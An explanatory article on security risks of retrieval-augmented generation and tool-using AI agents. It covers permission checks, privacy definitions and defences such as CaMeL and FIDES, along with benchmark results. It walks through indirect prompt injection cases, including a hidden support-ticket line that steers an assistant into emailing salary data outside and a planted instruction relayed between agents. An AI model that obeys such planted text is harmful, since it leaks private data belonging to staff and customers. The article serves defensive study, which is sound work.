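# Security risks of retrieval-augmented generation and AI agents that read internal data at run time

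## How internal data reaches a model when a question is asked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Before the model answers, the software around it fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Organisations use RAG so that a model can answer from material that was never in its training data, such as policies, contracts, email and customer records. Many also use agents, which are models that repeatedly call tools such as a mail client or a database query, read the results and decide what to do next.

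Retrieval-augmented generation and AI agents both bring internal data to a model at run time (or inference time), when someone uses the trained model, rather than during training. Both also create exposure, the chance that data reaches someone not entitled to it or that planted data changes the system's output or actions. Part of that exposure comes from the model, and the rest comes from the application layer, which is everything around the model that controls what it reads, whose permissions it uses, what it can do and where its output goes.

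For example, a company might run an assistant that employees question through a chat window. The assistant reads employees' mail, human resources (HR) files and the support tickets that customers submit, and it can send messages. Real products work in much the same way. According to Microsoft, its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, takes a user's prompt, adds material from that user's emails, chats and documents, sends the enlarged prompt to a language model and returns the response.

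### One document's path through the pipeline

Suppose the HR department saves a policy on parental leave, and months later an employee asks the company assistant how many weeks she can take. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from the file to her answer into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation, and response. The first two happen before anyone asks a question.

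An ingestion program copies the text of the file from a shared folder and splits it into chunks, short passages that a search can handle more efficiently than whole documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate 100-word passages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Split the same way, the leave policy would make perhaps fifty passages. Some systems instead break documents into triplets of entity, relation and entity, and *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes this option among its test settings.

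A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program stores the embeddings and the text in an index, which is the knowledge base. The knowledge base now holds a second copy of the HR document, which keeps the original folder's access rules only if someone built the pipeline to copy them.

When the employee asks her question, the system computes an embedding for it, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose embeddings match it best. Lewis and colleagues scored each match with a dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in an example with only two, a question at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the first chunk ranks higher. The retriever returns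 the k highest-scoring chunks, called the "top k". Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k set to 5 or 10.

Two features of this search matter for security. First, it matches meaning as well as wording, which is how Microsoft describes the index behind Copilot. The employee can therefore find the policy without knowing its title, and a search can return a passage from a disciplinary letter that nobody searching knew existed. Second, the search is imprecise. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how well models use retrieved text, treats every set of retrieved chunks as a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones, and doesn't assume that all the relevant ones were retrieved. An irrelevant chunk can make the answer less accurate, and it may also bring text into the model's input from a file that the employee has no right to open.

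The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. In its simplest form:

r = G(instruction + documents + question)

G is the generator, the language model with its parameters fixed. The instruction is text from the developer, usually called the system prompt, for example a direction to answer briefly and only from company documents. The documents are the k retrieved passages. The question is what the employee typed, the plus sign means joining pieces of text end to end, and r is the response. *LIT-RAGBench* uses the same three ingredients. *DenialRAG* (2026) leaves out the instruction and spells out the retrieval step instead:

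a = G(q, R_k(q, K))

Here, a is the answer, q is the question, K is the knowledge base, and R_k is the retriever that picks k passages from K. In a working product, the context usually also includes earlier turns of the conversation.

The developer writes the instruction and the employee writes the question, but anyone who can get text into K can write the documents. For the company assistant, that includes every customer who opens a ticket. A change in K can change the answer even when G stays the same.

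In the generation stage, the model produces the response r one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws on both the documents and what its parameters retain from training. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8 percent of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A tester who sees a sensitive fact in a response therefore cannot assume that it came from the knowledge base.

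The last stage delivers the response, which rarely goes only to the chat window. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its classification of attacks on AI systems that applications also use a model's output to fill in part of a web page or to build a command that runs without human supervision. Microsoft stores each exchange in the user's Copilot chat history. An output channel is any path by which data can leave, including a link, a loaded image, a file or a log.

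### When the model can call tools

In the pipeline above, the application searches once and the model then writes. An agent repeats the cycle. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The application puts a description of the available tools into the context. The model writes out a request, such as "open ticket 4512". The application carries out the request, appends the result to the context and runs the model again, and so on until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Each round follows the same pattern:

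action = G(context)

new context = context + action + result

If an employee asks the company assistant to deal with a ticket, the model may request the ticket, search her mailbox for earlier correspondence, and then request that a message be sent. She sees the last step but perhaps none of the text that led to it. The main difference from plain RAG is that the text from one round influences what the model requests in the next. A misleading ticket, which can distort an answer in plain RAG, can also determine which files an agent opens afterwards.

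Agents have also changed how retrieval works. Anthropic describes a move from searching everything up front towards "just in time" loading, in which the agent holds only file paths, stored queries or links and fetches the contents when it needs them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, combines the two methods by loading certain files at the start and finding others with search commands. For a security team, this means that the model can read whatever its tools can reach, not just the contents of a single index.

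Many agents also keep memory across sessions by writing notes to a file outside the context and loading them later. When a long conversation nears the model's input limit, the application may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Both practices create new copies of internal data. An assistant that takes a note from an HR file on Monday can load that note on Friday, even if HR has deleted the file by then.

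Every tool call runs under an account, and that account's permissions determine what the call can return. Copilot searches with the signed-in user's permissions, but agents that companies build themselves may not. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the person who builds an agent can attach a tool using personal credentials, which the agent then uses for everyone. If an HR manager connected the company assistant to the HR files this way, every employee who asked it a question would be searching with her permissions. Microsoft warns that this can lead to oversharing and gives administrators a way to control it. Microsoft (2026) lists the setting among common agent misconfigurations because it can allow privilege escalation. The list also includes passwords written into an agent's configuration and agents that send email to outside mailboxes or to addresses the model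 fills in. General standards are still in progress, and NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is taking comments through its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project.

### Data from training and data supplied at run time

A company could instead teach a model its internal data by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the model's training on the company's own files. Microsoft did not do this for Copilot. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* gives cost as one reason and the risk that a fine-tuned model "may not respect permissions" as another.

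Access permissions are hard to apply to data a model was trained on. Training uses all the documents to adjust one set of parameters, which serves every user. Those parameters have no separate entry for an individual document, such as a disciplinary letter, that an access rule could cover. To control access, a company would have to restrict who may use the model at all or train separate models for separate groups of staff. With data supplied at run time, the application can check what the requesting user may read before any passage enters the context. An advantage of this check, called retrieval-time authorization, is that engineers can state it as a formal condition and prove that it holds whatever the model does.

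Deleting a record from a retrieval store is also very different from removing its influence on a trained model, which requires machine unlearning. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing parameters to cancel the record's effect. Exact unlearning gives a stronger privacy guarantee but requires more computation. Approximate methods are vulnerable to attack, and researchers have recovered data that a model had supposedly unlearned.

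Once a document's chunks and their embeddings are removed from the index, no search can return them at run time. Lewis and colleagues showed that changing the index changes the answers. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked their system who held each office, using a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders correctly with the matching index, but only 12 percent and 4 percent with the other year's index. They did not retrain the system between runs. Its generator had 400 million parameters, far fewer than present models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but swapping the index works the same way now.

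Deleting a passage from the knowledge base may leave copies in chat histories, agent notes, logs and messages already sent, and an administrator has to find each of them. Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in people being able to read and rewrite the knowledge base. The ability to rewrite it also makes knowledge-base poisoning possible, in which an attacker adds or edits stored documents so that later answers or actions are wrong in a way the attacker chose.

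### What the application decides and what the model decides

The company assistant's behaviour is the product of two sets of decisions.

| Stage | The application layer decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Which sources to index, whose permissions apply, how many passages to return | In an agent, what to search for |
| Context | What to include, in what order and with what labels | Which parts to rely on and which to follow as instructions |
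| Tools | Which tools exist, under which credentials they run, which calls need a person's approval | Which tool to request, and with what arguments |
| Memory | How long to keep notes and which users' sessions can load them | What to write down |
| Output | Where the response goes, whether links and images load, what to log | The wording, including whether to repeat a passage or refuse |

Ordinary software makes the decisions in the middle column, using rules that an administrator can read and that give the same result each time. The decisions in the right-hand column come from a statistical process that developers can influence through training and instructions but cannot fix in advance. For example, a developer who wants to keep salaries private can write "do not reveal salaries" into the system prompt, but this works only as reliably as the model follows the instruction. If the application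 instead withholds salary files from searches by anyone outside HR, the model has no salary data to reveal to them.

This is why security specialists tend to focus on the application layer. Xu and colleagues argue that training a model to behave well or detecting malicious instructions can reduce harm once retrieved text has reached the generator, but that neither stops attackers from poisoning the knowledge base, manipulating retrieval or extracting private content. NIST suggests that system designers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

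Permissions do not prevent every leak, however. A support manager may be entitled to read both a customer's ticket and an HR note about the colleague who handled it. If she asks the assistant to draft a reply to the customer, both documents may legitimately enter the model's context. Whether the reply includes information from the HR note then depends on the model, unless the application holds the message for review. Preventing exposure depends most on the model in cases like this, where the user is allowed to see the data but the recipient is not.

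### Instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content a model will read, such as an email or a document, so that the model acts for the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. The attacker is a third party who may never have used the system, and the victim is often the person using it, whereas in the older, direct form of prompt injection the attacker is the person typing.

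A customer could easily attack the company assistant by submitting a support ticket with an ordinary complaint, followed by a line in white text on a white background that tells the assistant to look up staff salaries and send them to an outside address. When an employee later asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the application retrieves the ticket and puts it in the context, including the hidden line. If the model follows that line, it requests a search of the HR files and then a message to the outside address containing the salaries. The attack works only if the assistant can both read the HR files and send data out. Researchers have reported flaws of this general type in commercial products.

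Greshake and colleagues also described injections that last longer than one conversation. An injection that the application copies into memory can return in later sessions. An assistant that both reads and sends email could spread the malicious text to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

The application turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes each next token from everything before it. Developers label the parts, for example as a system message and a user message, but those labels are also tokens in the sequence. NIST traces many of the security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

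In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C accepts that the two attacks are alike but considers the comparison dangerous because he thinks it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions, marking off untrusted text or screening it for suspicious phrases, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting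 on their behalf. He advises constraining what the system can do with safeguards that do not depend on the model. His argument concerns what the design can guarantee. How often a model falls for a given injection varies between models and has to be tested.

### Four kinds of actor

An outsider can plant content without an account on the assistant. A customer with a ticket form, a job applicant with a CV, or anyone who knows an employee's email address can do it. NIST calls this capability resource control, meaning that the attacker can modify something the model will take in at run time.

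Some outsiders can use the chat window but have no access to the stored documents. The company assistant would face such attackers if the company opened it to customers on its website. By asking repeated questions, they can recover protected content from the knowledge base (an extraction attack) or find out only whether it contains a given document (membership inference). Membership inference alone can be damaging. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), someone questions a medical assistant to learn whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient. The paper sorts attackers by how much of the model's internals they can inspect and how much of the data they already know. It uses "insider" to mean someone who can see the parameters or embeddings, whether or not that person is an employee.

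An authorised user might ask for too much, such as when an employee with a valid login asks the assistant about a colleague's pay. If the folder settings allow her to open the file, the assistant can find it for her without any trick on her part. Whether she has done anything wrong depends more on company policy than on technology.

The careless insider intends no harm. Examples are an HR officer who saves a spreadsheet where the whole company can read it, a builder who connects a tool under a personal account, and an employee who pastes text from an unknown website into the chat. Attacker classifications such as NIST's and Arzanipour and colleagues' have no obvious place for such people, so a security test based on them alone could easily miss a spreadsheet left open to the whole company.

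## What can be proved about a system whatever its model does

Developers cannot guarantee what a language model writes, but some security properties hold regardless because they depend only on the software around the model. To prove such a property, researchers assume that the model does whatever an attacker wants with everything in its context.

### The authorization condition

A retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this mismatch the relevance-authorization gap. They write about systems that several customers or business units share, but the same condition applies to the staff of one company. For a question q from a user u, secure retrieval returns only these documents:

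{d in K : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

K is the knowledge base, θ (theta) is the lowest acceptable relevance score, and P is the access policy, which assigns "permit" or "deny" to each pair of user and document. Suppose the employee who asked the company assistant about parental leave works in sales, and θ is 0.5. Three chunks might score as follows.

| Chunk | Relevance | May she read it? | Returned? |
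|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a colleague about his leave | 0.81 | No | No |
| Parental leave policy | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| Canteen menu | 0.18 | Yes | No |

With the relevance test alone, the colleague's letter would come first. With both tests, only the policy enters the context.

This provably protects the letter, because the response is r = G(instruction + documents + question) and the letter appears in none of the three inputs. If HR rewrote the letter, the model would still receive the same context and produce each possible response with the same probability. The employee therefore learns nothing about the letter from the response, however she phrases her question and however badly the model behaves. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, which means that changing the secret does not change what an observer can see.

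The order of the two tests matters. If the system filters after ranking and the retriever returns only one passage, that passage is the letter, the filter removes it, and the employee gets no policy. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search. They treat late filtering as a loss of accuracy, not security, but a missing result can also hint that a file the employee cannot open contains a closer match.

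The proof assumes that the login system identifies the user correctly, that the database applies the filters it receives, and that each chunk carries the right access label, which the application attaches when it ingests the document. If an HR officer saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to everyone, P returns "permit" for the whole company, and the salaries leak even though the condition is met. The same happens if HR restricts a file after ingestion and nobody updates the label on the copy. Arceo and Narsing also exclude administrators with access to the servers, and side channels (indirect clues such as response time). Because the proof covers one context at a time, the application has to repeat the check for earlier turns of a conversation, saved notes and tool results. The proof does not cover facts that the model learned in training.

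### Formal definitions of privacy

Authorization determines who may receive a passage. It is less useful when a system is supposed to answer from records that the user may not read in full, as when a public medical assistant draws on patient notes. The developer then needs to know how much the answers reveal about those records.

Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game between an attacker and a referee. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, he picks a document that is in the knowledge base, and on tails, he picks one that is not. The attacker submits a question, receives the system's response together with the chosen document, and guesses how the coin fell. The system has document-level membership privacy if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance:

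|Pr(correct guess) − 1/2| ≤ a negligible amount

Suppose the document is a warning letter to a named salesman, and the attacker asks the company assistant whether HR has warned anyone in sales. If the responses let her guess correctly three times out of four, her advantage is 0.25 and the system fails. The game allows only one question, but a real attacker can usually ask many, so a system that passes may still be vulnerable.

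Document reconstruction means recovering the text itself. Arzanipour and colleagues count a leak when a response contains a sensitive passage word for word or, in a looser version, when its similarity to a retrieved document reaches a set threshold. A proof that a system never copies text would not show that it keeps the facts confidential. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocks copied runs of eight tokens. It reduced verbatim copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who adapted the questions over three attempts still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

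Differential privacy is a stronger promise. It requires a randomised system M to behave almost identically whether or not any one record is present. For any two knowledge bases X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(X) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) in S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, an attacker who sees one response can win the coin game at most 52.5 percent of the time. At ε = 1 the limit is 73 percent, and at ε = 10 it is above 99.99 percent, which guarantees almost nothing. Budgets add up, so ten questions at ε = 1 use a total of 10. The definition protects single records, so a person who appears in ten documents gets a correspondingly weaker guarantee.

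Differential privacy is harder to apply to RAG than it looks. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a retriever that adds random noise to each relevance score before choosing the top k documents, and they conclude that its output is differentially private. That does not follow, because even a noisy search can never return a document that is not stored. If the search returns the warning letter 60 percent of the time when the letter is in the knowledge base, that probability drops to zero when the letter is removed. No value of ε allows for that difference, so δ would have to be at least 0.6.

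Developers can instead add the noise while the model writes, by disturbing the probabilities from which it picks each token. Liu and colleagues report that with one such method, the perplexity of the text (a measure of how improbable it is) diverged at very strict privacy budgets, between 0.01 and 0.05. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because differential privacy requires that no single document affect the output much, and some answers, such as the number of weeks of parental leave, depend on a single document. Differential privacy is better suited to questions whose answers depend on many records, such as what customers complained about most last month. It is also rare in research on protecting RAG. In a review of 118 papers, Liu and colleagues found only six whose main result was a formal privacy bound or a statistical stand-in for one.

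### The confused deputy problem

An agent that calls tools with its own credentials instead of the user's can become a confused deputy, which uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Arceo and Narsing call this tool-mediated disclosure. Running every tool call with the user's permissions solves this problem, because the authorization condition then applies to tools as well as searches.

That solution does not stop indirect prompt injection. If an HR officer asks for a summary of the day's tickets, she is allowed to read the ticket with the hidden instruction, read the salaries and send email. Every permission check therefore passes when the agent follows the instruction and emails the salaries outside the company. To prevent this, the system has to track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

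### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data can affect anything important. The technique dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result.

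Labels can prevent the leak that permissions could not, in which a support manager's draft reply to a customer includes information from an HR note. The calculation is:

readers(ticket) = {manager, support team, customer}

readers(HR note) = {manager, HR}

readers(draft reply) = {manager}

The customer is not on the last list, so the application blocks the message. It does this even if the model left the HR note out of the reply, because the application cannot reliably tell which parts of the context the model used and so assumes it used all of them.

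Costa and colleagues combine the labels with two main rules. The rule on consequential actions allows a tool call, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the system to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Either rule would stop the email containing the salaries.

But an ordinary agent can do little under these rules, because it adds everything it reads to one context. Once the assistant has opened a ticket, the whole context is untrusted, and the application must block every consequential action that follows. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern to get around this. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

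### CaMeL: a complete plan before any data arrives

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich used the dual-LLM pattern in CaMeL, an agent design they published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works. Suppose the HR officer asks the assistant to summarize today's tickets and send the summary to her manager.

1. The privileged model receives her request but none of the tickets. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

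```
tickets = read_tickets("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", tickets)
send_message(to="manager", text=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model reads the tickets, including the hidden instruction, and returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary with labels for its sources and its permitted readers.
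4. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

The hidden instruction can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a search of the salary files, because the program contains no such line and the privileged model never reads the ticket. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot add new ones. The policies in step 4 cover attacks that change the data in the plan without changing the plan itself. For example, if the officer had asked the assistant to reply to "the address in the ticket", the attacker could have supplied any address.

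CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is complete, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two leaks. The first comes from code that does not run. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a salary is below a certain amount. If the salary is not below that amount, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as secret, even though "yes" now reveals that fact about the salary. A later line can then send the variable to anyone. The second leak comes from the loop that retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, and because the loop runs outside the tracked code, repeated attempts can reveal a secret one bit at a time. An attacker who controls only the tickets cannot write such a plan directly, so these leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, but a guarantee meant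 to hold whatever the model does must also cover badly written plans.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

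Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL's guarantee is a better reason to use it with such a model than the measured difference.

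*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that when a system tracks labels while an agent runs, a value loses its label once it enters the model's conversation as plain text. The paper instead has a compiler check the agent's code before the code runs, so that it cannot use data or tools in ways its permissions do not allow.

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

A CaMeL planner must plan for every case before it has any data. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop and hides untrusted data from the planner until that data is needed. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar.

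1. The planner requests the emails. Because their text is untrusted, the application stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The application restricts the answer to true or false.
3. The planner looks at this answer. It is untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can accept it.
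4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner requests a calendar entry using that variable. The application checks the labels and creates the entry.

The planner can also open the emails in full. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the application blocks consequential actions from that point on.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and lets a FIDES planner see true-or-false answers. It limits the number of steps, because a planner with unlimited steps would eventually obtain all the hidden information one bit at a time. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their evaluation because most of the test tasks did not need them.

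The formal guarantee from Costa and colleagues, called explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It prevents an agent from copying secret data to a place where an outsider can read it, but the agent's choice of actions may still depend on the secret. If the assistant books one meeting room for staff with high salaries and another for everyone else, the bookings reveal who earns more. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would essentially stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had read something secret. Their model also excludes timing and other side channels.

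### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated applications and plants injections in the data they read. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
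| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with policy checks, and 16 percent more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent, but it stopped every attack, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. Both attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged.

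The labels in this test were unusually good. AgentDojo does not supply labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to label its data from what it knows about each source, and any field it wrongly marked as trusted would be open to injection. Labels for who can read the data can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although they note that people may have shared it more widely.

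CaMeL similarly completes fewer tasks when its policy checks are on. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the checks off, it completed 67 percent of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71 percent using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 percent using either model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

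Even without policy checks, planning in advance makes an agent less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because a task needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. The smaller loss for stronger models supports the argument that the loss will shrink as models improve, although five models is a small sample.

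Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to protected agents. Many real agents ask a person to approve consequential actions, but benchmarks usually count an unprotected agent's tasks as complete without counting those approvals. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 percent. FIDES, which needs approval only when a policy check fails, completed 50.1 percent.

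Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1 percent. It builds on FIDES by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can look for a route that breaks no rules. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, that is, relabel it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

This is a good answer for organisations that already require approvals. Where agents act without asking, the relevant measure is still how far the completion rate falls below that of an unprotected agent. Endorsement is also risky because a user who endorses an email vouches for all of it, including any white-on-white text she cannot see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of approval screens that resist such tricks to future work.

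Nikolaou and colleagues try to save effort in a different way, by extending CaMeL to check a plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the system returns the offending sequence of steps to the planner for repair. A company could require, for instance, that a person approve any message to an outside address before the agent sends it. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

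Garby and colleagues address the missing proof with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that every LLMbda program satisfies a form of noninterference, even if it generates new code as it runs. The theorem still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. Their agent, RANDORI, first tests its plan on simulated data, so it can correct faults before any untrusted data arrives. It can also endorse data when a task requires it, which does not weaken the theorem's protection of secrets but does allow untrusted data to influence actions. With label checks always on, RANDORI completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off.

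### Trusted users and false content

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all trust the user. The policies Kolluri and colleagues used allow data to be sent out if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. An HR officer who asks the assistant to email the salaries to a friend would therefore succeed. These designs also trust tool descriptions, so they don't protect against a supplier who hides instructions in them.

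Labels record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. In the ticket example, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the assistant would send it to the manager without breaking any rule. An attacker can also use false content to choose which actions in an approved plan the assistant takes. If the plan is to alert the on-call manager when a ticket reports a security breach, a customer can trigger the alert by inventing a breach, without adding any action to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) classes this as a violation of data-flow integrity, since control-flow integrity remains intact.

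The damage an attacker can do depends on which branches the plan contains. In one of the banking tasks that Garby and colleagues gave to CaMeL, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. With policy checks off, attackers succeeded this way in two runs.

RANDORI's only failures, two out of 1,296 attacked runs, had a similar cause. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Preventing the agent from endorsing data blocked this attack, but it lowered the completion rate for banking tasks by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models Garby and colleagues tested this way. To recognise the forged request without giving up those tasks, the agent would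 need other evidence, such as the payee's bank details from an earlier invoice.

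## Experiments that keep the model and change the application

A proof about retrieval-time authorization applies to an idealised system, and a working product may contain mistakes that the idealised system doesn't have. To find out how much the application matters in practice, researchers can run the same model in two versions of the application and compare what leaks. Any consistent difference then comes from the application.

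### Retrieval with and without a permission check

Arceo and Narsing ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They invented three tenants (customers or departments that share one system) for finance, engineering and legal work, and gave each 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. The model was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested four configurations, varying whether the application checked permissions during retrieval and whether the agent's loop ran on a server or in the client, the program on the user's side.

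Each configuration received 300 cross-tenant probes, in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the permission check, 98 to 100 percent of probes returned at least one passage the user had no right to see, and with the check none did.

The experiment also included 90 injection probes, in which the user tried to get the system to break its rules, for example by posing as someone else. Without the check, 72 of the 90 leaked when the loop ran in the client and 56 when it ran on the server. With it, none leaked in either place. The manipulative wording does not seem to have helped, since these probes leaked less often than plain questions did. The search returned forbidden passages because they matched the question.

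These numbers count passages that the search returned, whether or not GPT-4o-mini repeated them in its answer. The user typed the injection probes directly, and no document contained hidden instructions, so the experiment did not test indirect prompt injection.

Both extremes were also fairly predictable, because the probes asked for forbidden documents and a correct check must withhold them. In a separate test, artificial embeddings made different tenants' documents look nearly alike, and 52 percent of queries leaked without the check. An ordinary company's rate would depend on what its staff ask. The zero leak rate with the check mainly shows that it worked as designed in OGX, the open-source framework where Arceo and Narsing, both of Red Hat, had built it.

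### Where the check runs

The check stopped every leak both in the client and on the server, but a check in the client works only if the client runs it. If the company assistant's desktop program chooses which search function to call, an employee can modify the program to call one that has no permission check, and the leak rate returns to what it was without the check. If the loop runs on the server, the employee controls the question but not how the search is done. Arceo and Narsing base this argument on the system's design, and none of their probes attacked the client.

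The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the login server, while the model took several seconds to answer. With the check on, moving the loop from the client to the server raised the median response time from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds. Under heavy load, the client version handled up to about twice as many requests as the server version. Arceo and Narsing consider the client version reasonable where every tenant is trusted.

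### Filtering before or after the search

Arceo and Narsing also measured how many useful passages late filtering loses. They used a database that could not filter during the search. It fetched five times as many passages as needed, and the application then discarded the forbidden ones. They report Recall@5, the share of relevant passages that reached the final five.

| Passages in the knowledge base | Recall@5 with late filtering |
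|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

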